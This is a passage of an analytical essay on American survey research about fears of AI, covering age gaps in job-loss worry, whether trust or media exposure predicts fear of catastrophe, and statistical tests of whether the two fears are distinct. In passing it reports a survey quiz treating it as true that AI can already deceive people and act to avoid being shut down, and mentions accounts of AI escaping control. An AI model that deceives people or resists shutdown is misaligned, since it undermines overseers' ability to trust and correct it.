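| Fieldwork | 19–23 March | 13–15 May | 22–28 June |
| Outcome | fewer job opportunities for people | fewer jobs available in the US | fewer US jobs over 20 years |
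| Sample | random, by telephone | opt-in, online | probability panel |
| Youngest adults | 81% (born 1997–2008) | 57% (under 30) | 73% (18–29) |
| Next group | 71% (born 1981–1996) | 65% (30–44) | 74% (30–49) |
| Next group | 67% (born 1965–1980) | 70% (45–64) | 72% (50–64) |
| Next group | 66% (born 1946–1964) | 66% (65 and over) | 63% (65 and over) |
| Oldest group | 57% (born 1928–1945) | – | – |

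Age bands can't explain the results, because someone born in 1997 turned 29 in 2026, so Generation Z was almost exactly the adult population under 30. The dates don't explain much either. For events to account for the results, the share of young adults expecting fewer jobs would have had to fall by 24 points in less than two months and then rise by 16 points in six weeks, while older people's views stayed much the same.

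The differences in wording don't obviously affect the young more than the old. Both "job opportunities" and "jobs available" might make a 22-year-old think of her search for a first job. Pew's 20-year horizon and "not sure" option could each lower its figures for older people as well as younger ones.

CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) suggests that young people were less pessimistic because they are more familiar with AI. Quinnipiac's poll makes this doubtful. In that poll, 64% of Generation Z said they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI, compared with 29% of baby boomers, but Generation Z was more pessimistic, so familiarity alone can't explain both results.

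The samples may better explain why the two polls differ on young adults. CBS used YouGov's opt-in panel, and opt-in results for young adults are often unreliable. Twenty-one percent of CBS's under-30s expected AI to *increase* the number of jobs, against 4% of Quinnipiac's Generation Z. CBS's under-30s were also much more likely than older people to say the government would "certainly" make sure AI is used appropriately (13%, compared with 3 to 5% in the other age groups). Some may have answered without reading the questions, but that can't explain the whole difference. More than half of them would have had to choose among the three answers at random to turn Quinnipiac's result for young people into CBS's.

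The two probability samples deserve more weight. In both, the oldest Americans are the least likely to expect fewer jobs, and adults under 30 are at least about as pessimistic as the middle-aged. The samples differ on whether the young stand out, and McClain and Park's, which is much larger, suggests that they don't. Among McClain and Park's respondents, under-30s were catching up. The share of them expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73%, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 rose by only three points.

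None of this shows which workers fear for their own jobs. On that question, Quinnipiac's figures show no trend with age: 26% for Generation Z, 34% for millennials, 25% for Generation X and 35% for boomers. But Anthropic's studies found the most worry among early-career workers. In the 81,000 interviews, Claude could infer career stage for only about half the respondents. It put people who mentioned homework in the early-career group, so some of that group may not have had a job to lose. It also put many people who ran their own business in the senior group, though they had no employer who could dismiss them.

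Experience may still offer some reassurance. In the later survey, Anthropic found that people with at least 15 years of experience thought AI could do a smaller share of their tasks than people in their first year thought it could do of theirs, by about ten percentage points. The experienced workers were especially likely to say that AI could never build trust or manage people.

### Holding occupation constant

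A difference between age groups may be due to the jobs they do. In this invented example, a pollster asks 1,000 workers under 35 and 1,000 older workers whether they worry about losing their own job to AI.

| | Under 35 | 35 and over | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 336 of 800 worried (42%) | 120 of 300 worried (40%) | 2 points |
| Manual workers | 44 of 200 worried (22%) | 140 of 700 worried (20%) | 2 points |
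| All workers | 380 of 1,000 worried (38%) | 260 of 1,000 worried (26%) | 12 points |

Worry is 12 points more common in the younger group overall, but young office workers are barely more worried than older office workers, and the same is true of manual workers. Most of the gap arises because 80% of the younger group work in offices, where worry is common, compared with 30% of the older group. A regression with age and occupation as predictors would give two points for being under 35 and 20 points for working in an office.

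Both age comparisons are correct, but they suit different purposes. A trade union looking for worried members should use 38% and 26%. A researcher studying whether being young makes people worry more should use the two-point gap that remains when occupation is held constant. Holding occupation constant can also widen a gap. If most of the young people had been waiting tables or stacking shelves, their jobs' low exposure to AI could have hidden a real tendency to worry more.

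In Jacobs' survey, age overlaps with country and occupation. The Indian respondents were 34 years old on average, compared with 40 to 44 in the other countries, and were also the most likely to have white-collar jobs. Comparing young and old people across the pooled sample would therefore partly mean comparing office workers with manual workers, and India with Europe and the United States. Jacobs includes country, occupation, education and income in the regressions for this reason. But the main regressions use the perceived threat from AI to predict how much guaranteed income people would want before quitting, so their age coefficients relate age to attachment to a job, not to fear of losing it.

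The regression by Hartley and colleagues comes closer, because it predicts fear of job loss and includes age, education and occupation group together. But they report the coefficient for hours of AI use and not the one for age. The regression also covers only people who use AI at work, and its occupation groups are broad. Paralegals and judges both count as "legal", although AI threatens paralegals' jobs far more.

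They could answer the question from their survey with little extra work. Since March 2026 they have also asked non-users the job-loss question, and they record each worker's age and detailed occupation. A regression on all those workers, with separate terms for age, detailed occupation and AI use, would show how much of any age gap remains. It couldn't explain why the three polls disagree, however. All three sampled the same country within about three months, so the mix of jobs in each age group was practically the same.

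## Finding out who fears catastrophe

No published survey seems to have tested the common claim that trust and media exposure predict catastrophic dread better than occupation or age do. To test it, a researcher would have to ask the same people about extinction and all four characteristics, then compare the four in one regression. The closest studies measure other things, such as average concern about AI or support for regulation. They suggest that people who distrust AI and its makers see more danger in it, and that this link is stronger than the one with age. The evidence on media exposure is much weaker, and there is hardly any on occupation.

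### Trust in science

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, analysed a May 2024 survey of 1,330 American adults. Respondents rated their concern about eight possible outcomes of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. The outcomes included a robot recommending cancer treatment, AI threatening a job the respondent had trained for, and fake photos circulating before an election. None involved extinction or mass death. The closest was that robots "could become sentient or conscious", which a person might find disturbing without thinking it dangerous.

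The researchers averaged the eight answers and looked for predictors of that average, so they measured general concern. Two people with the same average can fear different things. A sales manager who answers 7 about her job and 2 about conscious robots gets the same score as a student who answers 2 about his job and 7 about the robots, if their other answers match.

People who trusted science more were less concerned. Each additional point on the seven-point trust scale was associated with a concern score 0.17 points lower, so people at opposite ends would differ by about one point (6 × 0.17), other things being equal. Palm and colleagues list age among the characteristics they measured but report no coefficient for it, and they don't mention occupation, so we can't tell from their results whether trust in science predicts concern better than age or occupation does.

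To gauge trust, they asked whether science helps people to overcome almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones. That measures optimism about what science achieves, which is different from trust in scientists. People who trust scientists may be more afraid of catastrophe, because some of the best-known warnings about extinction come from scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton.

Concern about AI does not rise or fall steadily with a broader measure of trust in science. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults from 7 to 16 October 2025. Its index combined trust in science as a source of knowledge, deference to scientists in public decisions, and confidence that science benefits society. Fifty-three percent of people with low scores thought AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44% of those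 with middling scores and 48% of those with high scores. Age predicted the answer better than trust in science did, with 57% of people aged 18 to 25 seeing that level of risk and 44% of those aged 65 and over. This question also measured general concern, not fear of catastrophe specifically.

### Trust in government, companies and AI

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. Its main finding is about support for regulation. Age, gender, politics and other background characteristics explained 6 to 8% of the variation in whether people wanted to slow AI development or ban advanced systems. Adding trust in governments, AI companies and AI itself raised that to 20 to 28%.

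Trust seems to predict support for a ban better than age does, but support for a ban doesn't measure fear of catastrophe. The model also leaves out occupation.

The same paper contains more direct evidence. Bullock and colleagues asked people how much they agreed with four statements, on a scale from 1 to 7, and averaged the answers into an index of perceived risk. One statement was "AI is likely to cause human extinction". The other three said that robots and AI may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations, so three quarters of the index measures general harm. Extinction got the lowest average agreement, at 3.86, and harm to future generations the highest, at 5.07.

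The researchers report how this index correlates with trust and exposure. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that people who score higher on one measure tend to score lower on the other.

| Characteristic | Correlation with perceived risk |
|---|---|
| Trust in AI | −0.43 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.39 |
| Trust in governments | −0.31 |
| Trust in governments, combined with belief that they can regulate AI | −0.12 |
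| Exposure to AI and to news or stories about it | −0.11 |

If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of −0.43 means the half of the sample with more trust in AI scored about 1.1 points lower on perceived risk than the other half. For exposure, the gap is only about 0.3 points.

The three kinds of trust overlap, since people who trust governments also tend to trust AI companies (a correlation of 0.68). In a regression calculated from the published correlations, a rise of one standard deviation in trust in AI goes with a fall of 0.31 standard deviations in perceived risk when the other two kinds of trust are held constant. The equivalent fall is 0.19 for trust in AI companies and practically zero for trust in governments.

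Some of the link with trust in companies may come from how the questions were worded. The measure of that trust included a question on whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions. Anyone who fears losing control of AI would have to say no. Similarly, the measure of trust in AI included the statement "I trust robots", and someone who thinks robots may harm them is unlikely to agree.

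It is also unclear whether distrust causes fear or results from it. *Beyond the machine*, a 2026 study, uses the threat people perceive from AI to predict their trust in it, rather than the reverse. Both directions are plausible. Someone who has always distrusted technology companies may believe the worst about their products, and someone who reads a convincing account of how AI could escape control may stop trusting the companies. Bullock and colleagues interviewed people only once, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

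Trust in government may also depend on who is governing. In a YouGov survey of 2,177 adult US citizens from 18 February to 1 March 2026, 50% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats trusted the US government to use technology responsibly. Democrats may well have been the more trusting party in 2023, when the president was a Democrat. The people who distrusted the government when Bullock and colleagues collected their data may therefore not be the ones who distrust it now.

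The 2023 data are public, so anyone could repeat the analysis with only the extinction item and with age as a predictor. That would test the claim better than any of the published results do.

### Age and occupation

The 13-point gap that Eom and colleagues found between the youngest and oldest adults is equivalent to a correlation, across all adults, of only about −0.1 between age and seeing AI as very or extremely risky. The correlation is weak because most people belong to the age groups in between, where answers differ less. By this rough comparison, trust in AI and its makers is a much stronger predictor than age. However, the two surveys were more than two years apart, and neither result comes from a question about extinction alone.

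The best available figures on occupation come from YouGov's survey in February and March. Its extinction question was about "a technology", not AI in particular, so some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons. Overall, 41% of respondents were concerned and 45% were not. Among those who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned and 51% were not.

Technology workers were therefore not meaningfully more afraid than other people, but they were more likely to have an opinion. Only 6% gave neither answer, compared with 14% of the whole sample. They were also more likely to expect technology to eventually become more intelligent than people (54%, against 46% overall), but this apparently didn't make many more of them fear extinction.

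"Worked in the technology industry" is a crude category that includes receptionists as well as engineers, and people who left the industry decades ago. We also can't use it to learn about nurses or truck drivers. Quinnipiac University found a ten-point gap between white-collar and blue-collar workers in worry about their own jobs. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for a question about human extinction.

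### News, social media, fiction and executives

How much people have heard about AI doesn't reliably predict how they feel about it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's June and July 2026 survey, 89% of adults under 30 had heard at least a moderate amount about AI and 47% expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 69% and 30% of people aged 65 and over. Hearing more seems to go with pessimism across these age groups, but the pattern reverses when people are grouped by AI use. Among heavy users, 91% had heard at least a moderate amount and 29% were pessimistic, compared with 53% and 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month. All these figures measure general concern about AI, not fear of catastrophe specifically.

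Using AI and hearing about it may have opposite effects, and Bullock and colleagues' measure of exposure combines the two. People with more exposure perceived slightly less risk, but they also trusted AI more. The published correlations imply that, among people who trust AI equally, those with more exposure perceive slightly more risk (a coefficient of 0.13). Familiarity with AI plausibly reassures people while some of what they hear about it alarms them, though the data can't confirm this.

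A researcher would also have to separate the sources. News coverage can make people think about both the benefits and the dangers of AI. In a panel survey of Americans, Brewer and his co-authors found that people who used more technology news were more likely to describe AI both as social progress and as a Pandora's box. Eom and colleagues found more support for AI research among people who paid attention to news about the political or ethical implications of new technologies. Neither result involves a question about extinction.

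The evidence about social media is even more indirect. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute, sorted respondents by how well they could identify what AI can already do. Low scorers got their information mainly from social media and traditional news, and high scorers from science communicators and traditional news. Seventy-nine percent of high scorers said humanity's potential extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But a person can consider extinction a good reason for caution without expecting it or worrying about it.

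The two groups also differed in age, education and income, so social media may not be the reason one group was less afraid. Low scorers were generally less enthusiastic about reasons to develop expert-level AI. For example, 68% of them thought curing diseases was a good reason, compared with 91% of high scorers. The quiz also included questions on whether AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. The correct answer was yes, which gave an advantage to people who already believed AI was dangerous.

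In a 2020 University of Delaware survey of 1,900 American adults, 67% of those who often watched science fiction wanted to do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who didn't watch it. People who like technology probably watch more films about it, so the gap doesn't show that science fiction increases support for AI. The survey question also measured support rather than fear, and a fan of films like *The Terminator* could support AI research while believing that it might end badly. *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes news and entertainment as influencing people through diverging pathways, which is another reason not to combine them as "media exposure".

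Statements by AI executives have received enormous publicity but are the least studied of these sources. Listeners who trust an executive may believe his warning or feel reassured that a responsible person is in charge, while those who distrust him may dismiss the warning as marketing. In Engagious' July 2026 focus groups, executives' warnings worked fairly well on liberals but not on conservatives. Bryson Gillette found that people who wanted to continue developing advanced AI under current conditions were more likely than others to get information from AI companies, but they may choose those sources because they already like the technology.

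### Why frightened people may look for alarming news

Rasul (2025) explains in *It's all fake news* that people tend to choose media that match the attitudes they already have. Someone who is very worried about AI may subscribe to a newsletter on its dangers and click on headlines about rogue models. A recommendation algorithm would then show her more of the same. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, the journalist Matthew Hutson argues that people naturally engage more with threatening news, which gives publishers a reason to supply it.

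This can produce a strong link between news and fear even if the news frightens nobody. Suppose that 200 people in a town of 1,000 fear an AI catastrophe, and that 60% of them follow alarming AI news, compared with 20% of everyone else. Then 120 of the 280 people who follow the news are fearful (43%), compared with 80 of the 720 who don't (11%). A pollster who surveyed the town once would find a gap of 32 percentage points, and might conclude that the news was causing the fear.

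The audience at a Harvard University event in March 2026 shows how strong this self-selection can be. The event was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that advanced AI would cause human extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on the 89 attendees who completed surveys both before and after it. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was already 50% beforehand, while the median in Rethink Priorities' survey of Americans was about 15%. The Harvard question included disempowerment and assumed that AI development went ahead unimpeded, but those differences hardly account for such a large gap.

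Researchers can reduce this problem by interviewing the same people repeatedly. *The next media fueled moral technology panic* (2025) reports a Dutch study that did this in 2023. The researchers scored the wording of 2,056 news articles about ChatGPT from 17 outlets. They combined these scores with how many days a week each person used each outlet to estimate what coverage that person had seen in the four weeks before each interview. They also controlled for the person's previous answer, so that people who already held a strong view and chose outlets to match it would not be counted as influenced by the coverage.

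People who had seen more coverage were more likely to become aware of ChatGPT. The predicted share who would learn of it between interviews was 54% among those with high exposure and 45% among those with low exposure. But coverage that portrayed ChatGPT as powerful had no significant effect on how large an impact people expected it to have on society. Expected impact is an even broader measure than general concern, because a person can expect a large impact and welcome it. Still, the design would work just as well with a question about extinction.

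### Experiments that assign what people read

Randomly assigning what people read removes the problem of self-selection. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in content.

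Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various kinds of harm. This item covered catastrophe more widely and measured perceived likelihood more than worry. In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised the rating for existential risks by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, equivalent to 28 people in every 100 moving up by one point. The effect was similar in the third experiment, at 0.25 points. On a ten-point scale in that experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, which is proportionally smaller and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

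Reading headlines can therefore change what people think AI might do, at least for a few minutes. The effect could be larger in everyday life, where people see headlines repeatedly and from sources they have chosen, but they could also forget the headlines within the day. The existential headlines in the first experiment also raised ratings of AI's *immediate* risks by 0.18 points, so part of the effect may have been general alarm about AI.

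*Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* describes a much smaller experiment, conducted with 170 Americans shortly after the launch of Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents talk to one another. Participants who read about such networks saw AI as more of an existential threat than those who read about AI applications centred on people. The second article may have reassured its readers, which would explain some of the difference. Most of the effect came from heavy users of AI, but that finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because if half the sample were heavy users, only about 40 of them would have read each article.

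The Harvard event suggests that people who know little about the subject may be the easiest to persuade. Attendees' median estimate rose from 50% to 70% after a talk, a conversation with both sides represented, and a question-and-answer session. Among those who knew little, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while 20% of self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. The event had no control group, both subgroups must have been small, and people who answer the same questions twice in one evening may guess that the organisers hope for a change. But it makes sense that a single event would most influence people who hadn't heard the arguments before.

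None of these experiments compares the sources with one another. A researcher could show everyone the same warning and randomly attribute it to a newspaper reporter, an AI executive, a university scientist or a stranger on social media. Asking participants about extinction immediately afterwards, and again a month later, would show whose warnings frighten people and for how long. Measuring their trust in each source beforehand would also show whether trust makes a warning more frightening.

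### Party, gender and religion

Democrats are somewhat more likely than Republicans to fear extinction, but how much they differ depends on the question.

| Question | Type of outcome | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov, February–March 2026) | Extinction item, not specific to AI | 46% | 37% |
| AI is very or extremely risky for society (Eom and colleagues, October 2025) | General concern | 49% | 47% |
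| AI will have a negative impact on the US (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026) | General concern | 41% | 36% |
| Worried about losing own job or hours to AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026) | Job-loss worry | 35% | 21% |

YouGov's sample had roughly 700 people from each party, so the difference between the parties has a margin of error of seven or eight points. The nine-point gap on extinction is therefore probably real, but the true gap could be much smaller. The extinction gap is also smaller than the 14-point gap in worry about one's own job, so being a Democrat doesn't predict fear of catastrophe in particular. By September 2026, YouGov's question about AI and extinction showed a wider and growing gap between liberals and conservatives.

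Independents may view AI more negatively than either Democrats or Republicans. In Annenberg's summer survey, 46% of independents expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, and Fox News (2026) found in April that 64% of them had an unfavourable view of AI, compared with 61% of Democrats. Both questions measure general attitudes rather than fear of catastrophe, and Annenberg interviewed only 157 independents.

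Older research gives little reason to expect a large political divide. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that conservatives saw more risk in driverless cars and in AI that diagnoses illness. For AI in general, the link was weaker and not statistically significant. *In AI We Trust* reports that the link between trusting the people who manage AI and supporting the technology differs between liberals and conservatives. Because that study measured support for AI, it is still unknown whether trust protects both groups equally from fear of catastrophe.

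Women are more concerned about AI than men. In Palm and colleagues' regression, being a woman added 0.27 points to the average concern score, after controlling for AI use, trust in science and other characteristics. Eom and colleagues' survey found that 51% of women thought AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 45% of men, and the 2021 study on conservatism also found that men perceived less risk. All three results measure general concern. Quinnipiac University found a much larger gender gap, 16 points, in worry about one's own job. Without results by gender for a question about extinction, we can't safely assume that women are also more afraid of it.

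The findings on religion seem to conflict. Palm and colleagues found that more religious Americans were more concerned, by 0.08 points for each step on a seven-point scale, or about half a point between the least and the most religious. But *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students* found that students in Poland and the United Kingdom who practised their religion more often also had more trust in AI, measured by whether they considered it reliable, functional and useful. Both findings could be right, since a devout student might trust a chatbot to summarise a textbook and still worry about what AI will do to society. Neither study asked about extinction. The Clearer Thinking study comes closer to measuring fear of catastrophe. It found a link between spirituality and worry about superintelligence, but people can be spiritual without belonging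 to any religion.

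## Testing whether the two fears are separate

Someone who worries both about AI taking jobs and about AI ending humanity might have two separate fears, or one general unease about AI that underlies both worries. Researchers can test this by counting how many people hold both fears, comparing the characteristics that predict each one, or raising one fear in an experiment to see whether the other changes.

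These tests can give different results. Ruth, the hypothetical payroll clerk, might fear both losing her job and a machine takeover because she distrusts the companies that build AI. In a survey, her answers would be evidence that people with one fear tend to have the other. But once she retired, she would stop fearing for her job and still fear the takeover.

### Clearer Thinking's 16 concerns

Few researchers have asked the same people about both fears and published how the answers correlate. Clearer Thinking did so in October 2025, and Travis M. describes the study in *Study Report*. The website recruited 403 Americans through Positly, an online service that finds study participants. Participants rated 16 possible concerns about AI, shown one at a time in random order, from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned).

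The job item was "the large-scale replacement of human labor by automated AI systems", so it covered jobs in general, not just the participant's own. The superintelligence item described an AI that drastically surpasses people in every domain and gains the power to shape civilisation, perhaps harmfully. A random half of the participants also read a longer description of each concern, and only the longer superintelligence description mentioned the end of all life on Earth. The superintelligence item therefore measures fear of AI catastrophe broadly rather than fear of extinction specifically.

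Jobs ranked fourth, behind misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, and superintelligence ranked thirteenth. According to a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *what concerns people about ai*, misinformation averaged 3.2 and jobs 2.8. Superintelligence must have averaged between 2.24, the score of the item just below it, and about 2.7. Although it ranked nine places lower than jobs, it was therefore at most a little over half a point behind. Autonomous weapons and handing more and more control to AI, which also touch on catastrophe, ranked sixth and seventh.

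People who rated one concern highly tended to rate the others highly too. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48, so one rating typically accounts for about 23% of the variation in another (0.48²). Travis M. gives no figure in the text for jobs and superintelligence, but reports that every pair was significant at p < 0.002, which requires a correlation of at least 0.15 in a sample of 403. The average of 0.48 is a reasonable guess for this pair, though the true figure could well be lower, since jobs and superintelligence have less in common than, say, inequality and the concentration of power.

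A larger survey gives a similar average. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) uses an online Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, conducted between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated their agreement with four statements about AI's risks from 1 to 7. One was that AI is likely to cause widespread job displacement and unemployment, and another was that unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity. The other two were about people losing control over their lives and political parties manipulating voters.

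The researchers report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer a set of items. For *k* items, an alpha of α implies an average correlation of roughly α ÷ (*k* − (*k* − 1)α). The American alpha was 0.81 for four statements, which gives 0.81 ÷ (4 − 3 × 0.81), or 0.52. The average correlation is 0.47 for all nine countries together and ranges from 0.38 in Taiwan to 0.53 in France. Each figure is an average over six pairs of statements, so it doesn't establish the correlation between jobs and extinction either.

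### How many people would hold both fears

Suppose that 64% of people worry about job losses and 40% fear a catastrophe. If the two fears were unrelated, about 26% (0.64 × 0.40) would have both. Finding that about a quarter of the public has both fears therefore wouldn't show that they are connected.

If the yes-or-no answers had a correlation *r*, the share of people holding both fears would be *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)), where *p* and *q* are the shares holding each fear. With *r* = 0.48, this would be 0.256 + 0.48 × 0.235, or about 37%.

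| | Unrelated | Correlation of 0.48 | Largest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fears | 26% | 37% | 40% |
| Only job losses | 38% | 27% | 24% |
| Only catastrophe | 14% | 3% | 0% |
| Neither | 22% | 33% | 36% |

With this correlation, 92% of those who fear catastrophe would also worry about jobs, but only 58% of those who worry about jobs would also fear catastrophe. The two fears would still be far from identical, because more than a quarter of the population would worry about jobs but not catastrophe.

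The 37% is probably too high for a pair of concerns like Clearer Thinking's, because the 0.48 there comes from ratings on a five-point scale. Turning ratings into yes-or-no answers discards information and usually lowers the correlation. If people's underlying worries followed a bell curve and correlated at 0.48, the yes-or-no answers would correlate at only about 0.3, and 33% would hold both fears. A researcher who has the individual answers can count the people who reported both fears instead.

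### One factor or several

Clearer Thinking also ran a factor analysis, which tests whether a few underlying dimensions can explain the answers to many questions. One factor accounted for about half of the variation in the 16 ratings. This is nearly the same evidence as the correlations, although Travis M. presents the two as separate evidence for a general level of concern about AI. If 16 items all correlate at 0.48, the main factor has to account for (1 + 15 × 0.48) ÷ 16, or 51%, of the variation.

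The analysis was also unlikely to find a separate factor for jobs. A factor emerges when answers to several questions correlate more strongly with each other than with answers to the rest, and only one of the 16 concerns was directly about losing work.

Studies with more questions on each subject do find separate factors. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism* gave university music students a Chinese version of the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, which has 21 items, six of them about job replacement. The alpha for the whole scale was 0.952, which implies an average correlation between items of about 0.49, almost exactly Clearer Thinking's figure. Yet the answers supported four factors, including one for job replacement, so job-loss worry can be a distinct fear even when the average correlation is nearly 0.5. The other factors covered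 learning to use AI, its risks to society and human-like machines, but not extinction, so the study can't show that job-loss worry is distinct from fear of catastrophe.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on AI headlines partly test whether the two fears are separate. Participants' ratings of existential risks formed one factor, and their ratings of immediate risks, which included job losses, bias and misinformation, formed another. They conclude that the two are distinct constructs. But distinct factors can still correlate strongly, as height and weight do, and the second factor doesn't isolate worry about jobs.

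### People who give everything a high rating

Some people choose "very concerned" for almost anything a pollster mentions, and others rarely do. This difference alone would make all the ratings in a list rise and fall together. A critic could therefore say that the 0.48 comes entirely from how people answer questionnaires.

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, offer some evidence on whether the two fears are separate, although their data include no question about extinction. They used a Pew survey from August 2024 that asked about six concerns over AI, including job losses, and about dangers on local roads. They sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups using latent class analysis, which groups people by their patterns of answers. In three of the groups, people gave similar ratings to all six concerns: typically "extremely concerned" in the most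 alarmed group (29%), mostly "very concerned" in the largest (43%), and mostly "somewhat concerned" in another (18%). The remaining 11% gave mixed and generally lower ratings.

Rafe and colleagues argue that the groups differ in kind, not just in how concerned they are. That seems doubtful for the three largest groups, because each gave much the same answer to every question. No group worried a lot about jobs but little about privacy.

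As the critic would expect, the most alarmed group was also more concerned about problems on the roads. On a scale where 1 meant a major problem and 3 meant no problem, it rated speeding at 1.38 on average, compared with 1.59 in the least concerned group. But people who were "very concerned" about AI rated speeding at 1.39, almost the same as those who were "extremely concerned". If a tendency to choose the strongest answer explained the difference between these two groups, their speeding ratings should have differed too. However, the road questions had only three possible answers, which would make such a tendency harder to detect.

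One result in the survey by Jungherr and colleagues may be another sign of this habit. They expected people who saw more risks in AI to support its military use less, but found the opposite. They suggest that some people see military AI as a strategic necessity. A simpler possibility is that some respondents prefer high numbers, since a high number meant more risk in one set of questions and more support in the other. Ipsos had already excluded 1,388 people for rushing or giving the same answer throughout, so careless respondents can't explain much of this result, but people with a milder preference for high numbers could have passed the checks.

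Clearer Thinking's participants did distinguish between concerns. More conservative participants were less concerned about inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and discrimination (−0.16), but not noticeably less concerned about the other 14 items on the list. A general habit of giving high or low ratings would have affected all 16. Participants were also much less worried about AI systems suffering than about anything else, but this doesn't rule out such a habit, because someone who rates everything a point higher than her neighbour can still rate AI suffering lowest.

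Part of the correlation probably comes from people's habit of giving similar answers to every question about worry. A pollster could measure how much by asking, on the same answer scale, about a few worries unrelated to AI, such as speeding or food poisoning. Suppose worry about jobs and worry about superintelligence correlate at 0.48. If each correlates at 0.3 with the average of the unrelated worries, holding that average constant lowers the 0.48 only to 0.43, but if each correlates at 0.6 with it, the 0.48 falls to 0.19. The adjusted figure is a conservative estimate because the adjustment would also remove some real correlation, since an anxious person may truly fear both AI and food poisoning.

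Subtracting each person's average across the 16 AI concerns would be a poor substitute because it forces the correlations between the adjusted scores to average about −0.07. The two fears would then look unrelated whatever people felt.

### When a predictor matters for only one fear

If worry about job loss and fear of catastrophe were the same thing, the same characteristics should predict both. Clearer Thinking's regression can't test this because it predicted each person's average across all 16 concerns. Its 12 characteristics, including age, gender, education, income and politics, explained 8% of the variation in that average. With so many characteristics and so few people, chance alone would produce about 3%. Only being a woman and being spiritual made a significant and non-negligible difference.

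The study also looked at each concern separately. Spirituality had a correlation of 0.20 with concern about superintelligence, but no characteristic had a significant correlation above 0.15 with concern about jobs. These results don't show that spirituality affects fear of catastrophe but not worry about jobs, because its correlation with the job item could have been 0.14, just too low for Travis M. to list. If the two concerns correlate at 0.48, spirituality's correlation with concern about jobs would have to be below about 0.10 for the difference to be statistically significant.

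Researchers often make this mistake with regression coefficients. Suppose trust in AI companies has a coefficient of 0.20 for one fear and 0.10 for the other, ignoring the signs, each with a standard error of 0.08. Dividing each coefficient by its standard error gives 2.5 and 1.25. Only the first exceeds 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, so the researcher reports that trust predicts one fear but not the other.

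That conclusion requires a test of the gap itself, which is 0.10. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.08² + 0.08²), or 0.113, and the gap would be 0.88 times its standard error. When the same people answer both questions, the estimates are usually correlated, which makes the estimate of the gap more precise. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is √(0.08² + 0.08² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.08 × 0.08), or 0.08. The ratio is then 1.25, well below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.06 to 0.26, so trust might matter equally for both fears or much more for one. The study would need about two and a half times as many people for a gap of 0.10 to reach significance.

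In American polls, the gap between the parties is 14 points for worry about one's own job and nine points for concern about extinction. The five-point difference between these gaps is smaller than the margin of error on the extinction gap alone, so the polls don't show that party matters more for one fear than for the other.

### A joint model of both fears

To test the gap properly, a researcher can put both fears in one regression. Each person contributes two rows of data, one with her rating for job losses and one with her rating for catastrophe. With trust as the predictor, the model is:

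rating = *a* + *b* × catastrophe + *c* × trust + *d* × (catastrophe × trust)

Here "catastrophe" equals 1 in the row for catastrophe and 0 in the row for jobs. The predictor's coefficient is *c* for worry about job loss and *c* + *d* for fear of catastrophe. The test is whether *d*, the difference between them, is zero, and its standard error has to allow for the correlation between each person's two answers. With several predictors, each gets its own *d*, and a single test can check whether they are all zero.

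A researcher can get the same *d* more simply by subtracting each person's job rating from their catastrophe rating and using the predictors to explain the difference. Subtracting also removes the effect of a habit of giving high ratings, as long as the habit raises both answers by the same amount. Clearer Thinking already has the ratings needed to do this for jobs and superintelligence.

The method works only if both questions measure the same thing on the same answer scale. If most people are already "extremely concerned" about jobs, no characteristic can raise that rating much further, and this ceiling will distort *d*. A nonsignificant *d* also doesn't prove that the predictor works the same way for both fears, unless its interval is narrow enough to exclude any difference large enough to matter.

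### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

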